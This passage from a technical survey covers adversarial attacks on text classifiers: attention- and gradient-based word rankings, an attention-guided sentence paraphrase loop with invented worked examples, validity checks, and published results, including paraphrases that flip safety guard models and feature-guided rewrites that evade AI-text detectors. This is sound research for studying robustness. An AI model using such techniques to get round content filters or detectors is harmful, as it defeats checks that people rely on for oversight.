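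Tuck and Verma therefore also checked whether each ranking put the changed words near the top. They used normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure that gives more credit for words found early. In its usual form, with $c_r=1$ if the word at rank $r$ was changed and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\mathrm{NDCG}@k=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k}c_r/\log_2(r+1)}{\text{the same sum for a perfect ranking}}$$

If the attack changed only one word, a ranking scores 1 if that word comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0.33 if it comes seventh. Gradients consistently ranked the replaced words highest, and rollout did notably worse, so the difference in detection accuracy is unlikely to have come only from the clue in the size of the gradient scores.

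They also measured recall, the share of changed words that appear in the top 20. On Yelp reviews with RoBERTa, gradients found more than 80% of the changed words when an attack had changed between one and six. Rollout's recall dropped sharply beyond six changes and fell below 40% for the most heavily altered texts, much like random choice. Gradients kept higher recall on the same texts, though some decline is unavoidable for any ranking because 20 positions can't hold 40 changed words.

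Misspellings are a partial exception, because rollout was competitive at ranking misspelled words. With DeBERTa on news items, it gave the best detection accuracy, 0.902 compared with 0.897 for gradients, a difference of five texts in a test set of 1,000. With RoBERTa, rollout was slightly worse than random choice on all three datasets. On long film reviews, the detector classified about 93% of texts correctly even when words were chosen at random, so ranking them could add little.

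For misspellings, better rankings also weren't associated with better detection. The rank correlation was −0.10, compared with 0.52 for TextFooler and 0.66 for BERT-Attack. A misspelled word often splits into several unfamiliar tokens, so adding up token scores, as Tuck and Verma do, could help any ranking find the word, whether or not the word influences the label.

Finding words that an attack has already changed is a different task from choosing words to change. In one example, an attacker changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", which made the classifier give the wrong label. A detector has to find "Spotless" in the altered text, whereas the attacker had to predict from the original that replacing "Perfect" could cause the error. A ranking can be good at detection because the new word strongly affects the altered text, and still be poor at predicting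 the effect of replacements in the original. Gradients also did better than attention alone in the masking tests by Eggen and colleagues, which used original texts but removed words without replacing them.

The attacks' own selection rules may also have favoured gradients. TextFooler chooses words by deletion, as does *BufferSearch* (2023). According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), BERT-Attack chooses the words whose masking most lowers the probability of the correct label. Yoo and colleagues trace a similar rule, which replaces each word with a placeholder, to the 2018 paper that introduced DeepWordBug. The words changed in Tuck and Verma's tests therefore mostly had high deletion or masking scores in the original texts. Jain and Wallace found that gradients agree with deletion scores better than attention does, at least in recurrent networks. If the attacks had chosen words by attention, rollout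 might have found more of the changed words.

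## Paraphrasing the most attended phrase or sentence

Attention can fall next to an influential word instead of on it, so an attacker may do better to paraphrase the whole phrase or sentence. The attacker then needs a single attention score for each phrase or sentence. A sentence also has no fixed list of replacements like a word's synonyms, so the attacker can only sample paraphrases, and an untried one might work even if all the sampled ones fail.

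### From word scores to a sentence score

Let $a_j$ be the attention score of word $j$, scaled so that the scores for the whole text add up to 1. The simplest scores for a sentence $s$ with $n_s$ words are the sum and the mean:

$$\text{sum}_s=\sum_{j\in s}a_j,\qquad \text{mean}_s=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j\in s}a_j$$

They pick different sentences in this invented review:

| Sentence | Words | Sum | Mean |
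|---|---|---|---|
| We saw it on a wet Sunday with my parents and two of their old friends. | 16 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| A superb film. | 3 | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| The lead actor gives a warm and funny performance. | 9 | 0.36 | 0.040 |

The first sentence has the highest sum, but it expresses no opinion. It ranks first only because it is long, with 57% of the words and 40% of the attention. "A superb film" has the highest mean, but using the mean penalises long sentences. If the reviewer had written "All things considered, it is a superb film" and the sentence still received 0.24 in total, its mean would fall to 0.03, and the third sentence would rank first.

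An experimenter could instead take each sentence's share of the attention and subtract the share it would get if attention were spread evenly, which gives scores of −0.17, 0.13 and 0.04. Long sentences then no longer score higher just for being long, but padding a sentence with unimportant words still lowers its score. Full stops can act as attention sinks, and including them distorts the mean attention most in short sentences.

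A hierarchical attention network doesn't require this choice, because its second pooling layer gives each sentence its own weight. BERT has no such layer, so an attacker would have to take sentence weights from a surrogate model.

A further problem is that phrases nest. "A superb film" is part of "a superb film about grief", and summing the word scores can never rank the shorter phrase above the longer one. Averaging them favors short phrases instead, because a phrase's mean can't exceed the score of its highest-scoring word. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, limit the problem by using a parser to find phrases and discarding those whose grammatical structure is too deep. Their attack, PLAT, ranks the phrases by masking scores, not by attention.

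### The paraphrase loop

Against a sentiment classifier, an attention-guided attack on sentences would go as follows:

1. Compute a score for every sentence and select the highest.
2. Generate several paraphrases of it.
3. Discard any that change the meaning or the true label.
4. Run the classifier on the review with each remaining paraphrase in place.
5. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise keep the paraphrase that lowers the original label's probability most, if any does, and move on to the next sentence.

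Suppose the classifier gives the invented review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the attacker selects "A superb film".

| Paraphrase | Passes the checks | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| The film is excellent. | Yes | 0.93 |
| You won't see a finer film. | Yes | 0.41 |
| A decent film. | No, the praise is weaker | Not tested |
| An awful film. | No, the true label changes | Not tested |

The second paraphrase flips the label. The last two cost no queries, because the attacker discards them before running the classifier.

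In this loop, the classifier's output only helps to choose among finished paraphrases. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) proposes using the classifier's class probabilities earlier, to adjust the distribution from which the generator samples candidates.

Using attention to rank sentences saves few queries. Ranking by deletion takes one query per sentence, or 16 for a 16-sentence review. If the attacker tests ten paraphrases per sentence, an attention ranking that makes the attacker try two extra sentences adds 20 queries, more than it saved. Testing ten paraphrases of all 16 sentences takes only 160 queries, so an attacker may not need a ranking. A good ranking helps more when each element has many candidates. PLAT generates 5,000 candidates for each phrase, although its success rate began to level off at about 500.

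### Checking the meaning and the true label

A paraphrase can preserve the label without preserving the meaning, as "A decent film" does. That may be enough to test whether a classifier recognises positive reviews, but testing whether it treats equivalent texts alike requires a paraphrase that also preserves the meaning.

Automatic similarity checks can miss even a reversal of meaning. In an example from Lei, Cao and colleagues, a reviewer complains that the quality of the food "has really plummeted". CLARE, which filters its candidates by sentence similarity, changed "plummeted" to "soared". The classifier then switched its label to positive, which was arguably correct for the altered review.

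PLAT instead checks the label with a language model fine-tuned on texts from each category. If $L(b\mid y)$ is the likelihood of the new phrase $b$ in its context, given category $y$, the attack computes

$$R=\frac{L(b\mid y)}{\max_{y'\ne y}L(b\mid y')}$$

and keeps phrases for which $R$ is at least 1. In a negative review, a replacement must therefore be at least as typical of negative reviews as of positive ones. PLAT flipped the complaint about the food with "has also somewhat plummeted", which is milder but still negative.

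People read 100 successful attacks by each method on Yelp reviews. They judged that PLAT had preserved the original sentiment in 77.1% of them, compared with 49.8% for CLARE and 53.5% for MAYA, an attack that replaces words and paraphrases phrases. None of the three kept the original meaning in more than 40% of the reviews. An attack's success rate can therefore be far higher than its rate of producing valid paraphrases that fool the classifier.

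### Why the cause is harder to identify

Unlike a single-word replacement, a paraphrase can change several words, their order, the grammar and the length at once. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) compares word-level edits with paraphrases of a review that "suffers from unlikable characters and a self-conscious sense of its own quirky hipness". One word-level edit only inserted "gains". A paraphrase model turned the text into "Unlikable characters may even have a self-conscious hipness", and a version of the model fine-tuned for attacks produced output containing "hip hop habit".

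In the invented review, the paraphrase "You won't see a finer film" removes "superb", adds a negation and addresses the reader. Any of these changes could have flipped the label. The paraphrase also changes the attention weights, and the attacker chose the sentence because of a high score on words that are no longer there.

Changing the word order alone may be enough to change a classifier's prediction. In an example from Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, a classifier correctly labelled "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" negative, but labelled "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" positive, although the words are almost the same. If an attention ranking had picked this sentence because of the word "pleasure", the attack would have succeeded without changing that word.

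Narrower edits can distinguish between some of these explanations. The attacker can replace only "superb", then restore it and change only the sentence's structure. If only the first edit flips the label, the word itself is the more likely cause.

### The low-attention control

Paraphrases can flip a classifier's labels even when no particular phrase or sentence was chosen for paraphrasing. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, on ordinary paraphrases. For texts that the models had confidently rated safe, at most 0.8% of labels flipped. Depending on the model, 24% to 83% flipped for texts with scores between 0.25 and 0.75, and 36% to 75% flipped for texts confidently rated unsafe.

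Net accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. *perturber* (2026), which presents a library of edits meant to preserve meaning, tested language models on multiple-choice questions. One kind of edit changed around fifty answers on each model but left accuracy almost unchanged, because it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

To find out whether attention helped, an experimenter needs a second attack on the same text. This attack should paraphrase a sentence of about the same length that received little attention, using the same generator, checks and query budget. Both attacks start from the same classifier confidence, and both include whatever damage paraphrasing itself does.

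Suppose an experimenter runs both on 200 reviews:

| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Both paraphrases flip the label | 25 |
| Only the high-attention one does | 35 |
| Only the low-attention one does | 15 |
| Neither does | 125 |

The attention-guided attack succeeds on 30% of the reviews and the control on 20%, so at most a third of the attack's success rate is due to the choice of sentence. Of the 50 reviews where only one attack works, the attention-guided attack accounts for 35. If the choice made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

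The comparison is fair only if both sentences get the same number of valid paraphrases. A sentence that expresses an opinion is harder to reword without changing the label, so more of its candidate paraphrases may fail the checks. The experimenter should also compare how many words each paraphrase changes. Choosing two sentences of the same length requires longer texts than the invented review, whose sentences have 16, 3 and 9 words.

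A clear improvement over this control would show only that highly attended sentences are better targets than sentences that receive little attention. Deletion scores could still be a better way to choose the target, so a full experiment would also paraphrase the sentence with the highest deletion score and one chosen at random.

### What paraphrase attacks have achieved

Early attacks did not use attention. Iyyer and colleagues trained a network to rewrite a sentence to fit a given grammatical template, using millions of paraphrases made by translating Czech text into English. They made ten rewrites of each film-review sentence without feedback from the classifier, a recurrent network. At least one rewrite caused an error on 41.8% of the sentences, compared with 20.2% for ten paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Czech and back. Crowd workers gave the original label to 77.1% of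 a sample of the successful rewrites and to 68.1% of the back-translations. Adding such rewrites to the training data reduced the share of sentences on which the attack succeeded from 41.8% to 31.4%.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, did use feedback. Their greedy search looks through all the sentences for damaging paraphrases, then replaces individual words. One Yelp review praises a dog groomer at length and mentions the low prices near the end, in a sentence that a reader would probably not pick as the most important. The attack changed that sentence to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below", and a recurrent classifier's prediction went from 100% positive to 100% negative.

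A greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best achievable result if each change adds less the later it is made. Lei, Wu and colleagues proved that this condition holds for two simplified kinds of classifier. It fails when either of two sentences is enough to sustain the classifier's prediction without the other, as was the case with "great" and "superb".

Perturbing larger parts of a text takes more editing but doesn't always make an attack more successful. Lei, Cao and colleagues compared attacks on BERT at several levels of text. Of these attacks, only StyleAdv rewrites whole texts, imitating styles such as poetry or tweets. The edited share is the number of word edits divided by the length of the text.

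| Attack | Element changed | Success, Yelp | Share edited, Yelp | Success, news | Share edited, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 94.5% | 11% | 65.5% | 29% |
| PLAT | Phrases | 98.4% | 17% | 95.7% | 34% |
| MAYA | Words and phrases | 97.0% | 43% | 94.2% | 64% |
| StyleAdv | Whole text | 90.1% | 96% | 79.6% | 97% |

More recent comparisons of word replacement with full paraphrase disagree. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) attacked five transformers that classify sentiment in Bangla. Replacing words flipped 54.2% of the labels with BAE, which takes its replacements from a language model, and 32.1% with TextFooler. Back-translation flipped 21.5%, and paraphrasing the whole text flipped 15.3%.

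The test favoured the word-level attacks. They could try many replacements, while the paraphrase attack made only one attempt per text. The researchers had also trained the victim classifiers to resist attacks, and two of the three training schemes used only paraphrases or back-translations. The researchers checked meaning only with an automatic similarity score, so some of BAE's successes may be invalid.

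Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, found the reverse on modern misinformation detectors. Rewriting whole claims succeeded 20% to 40% of the time, while word-level attacks succeeded at most 3.9% of the time, though the word-level attacks had to rely on surrogate models.

### Guidance from inside the classifier

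Rewriting can work much better when information from the classifier guides it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) studied detectors of AI-written text that base their decisions on interpretable features, which are internal patterns with plain-language descriptions. Repeated rewriting guided by these features flipped the detectors' decisions on 60% to 100% of the documents, while a generic baseline flipped at most 8.7%. Repetition explains part of the gap, but a single guided rewrite also worked better than generic ones.

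A feature's importance score also correlated with how much the detector's output changed when a rewrite targeted that feature, with rank correlations from 0.36 to 0.81. But the rewrites changed other features too. In one set of tests, the targeted features shifted by 0.25 on a normalised scale and the others by 0.22, so even a targeted rewrite may not isolate the effect of one feature.

These importance scores measure how much a feature pushes the detector towards a particular label, which attention weights do not, so the success of feature guidance can't be credited to attention.

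No published experiment appears to have selected a sentence by attention, paraphrased it and compared the result with that of paraphrasing another sentence. Maheshwary and colleagues left extending word scoring to sentences for future work. The attack by Waghela and colleagues is similar, but it replaces single words. The method in *Adversarial Lens* can rewrite longer stretches, but it doesn't use attention to choose what to change.

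The closest evidence on sentences is Serrano and Smith's test, in which setting the largest sentence weight to zero usually left the label unchanged. Paraphrasing that sentence could change the label less often, because it preserves the sentence's evidence for the label, or more often, because it can introduce wording that leads the classifier to the wrong label.
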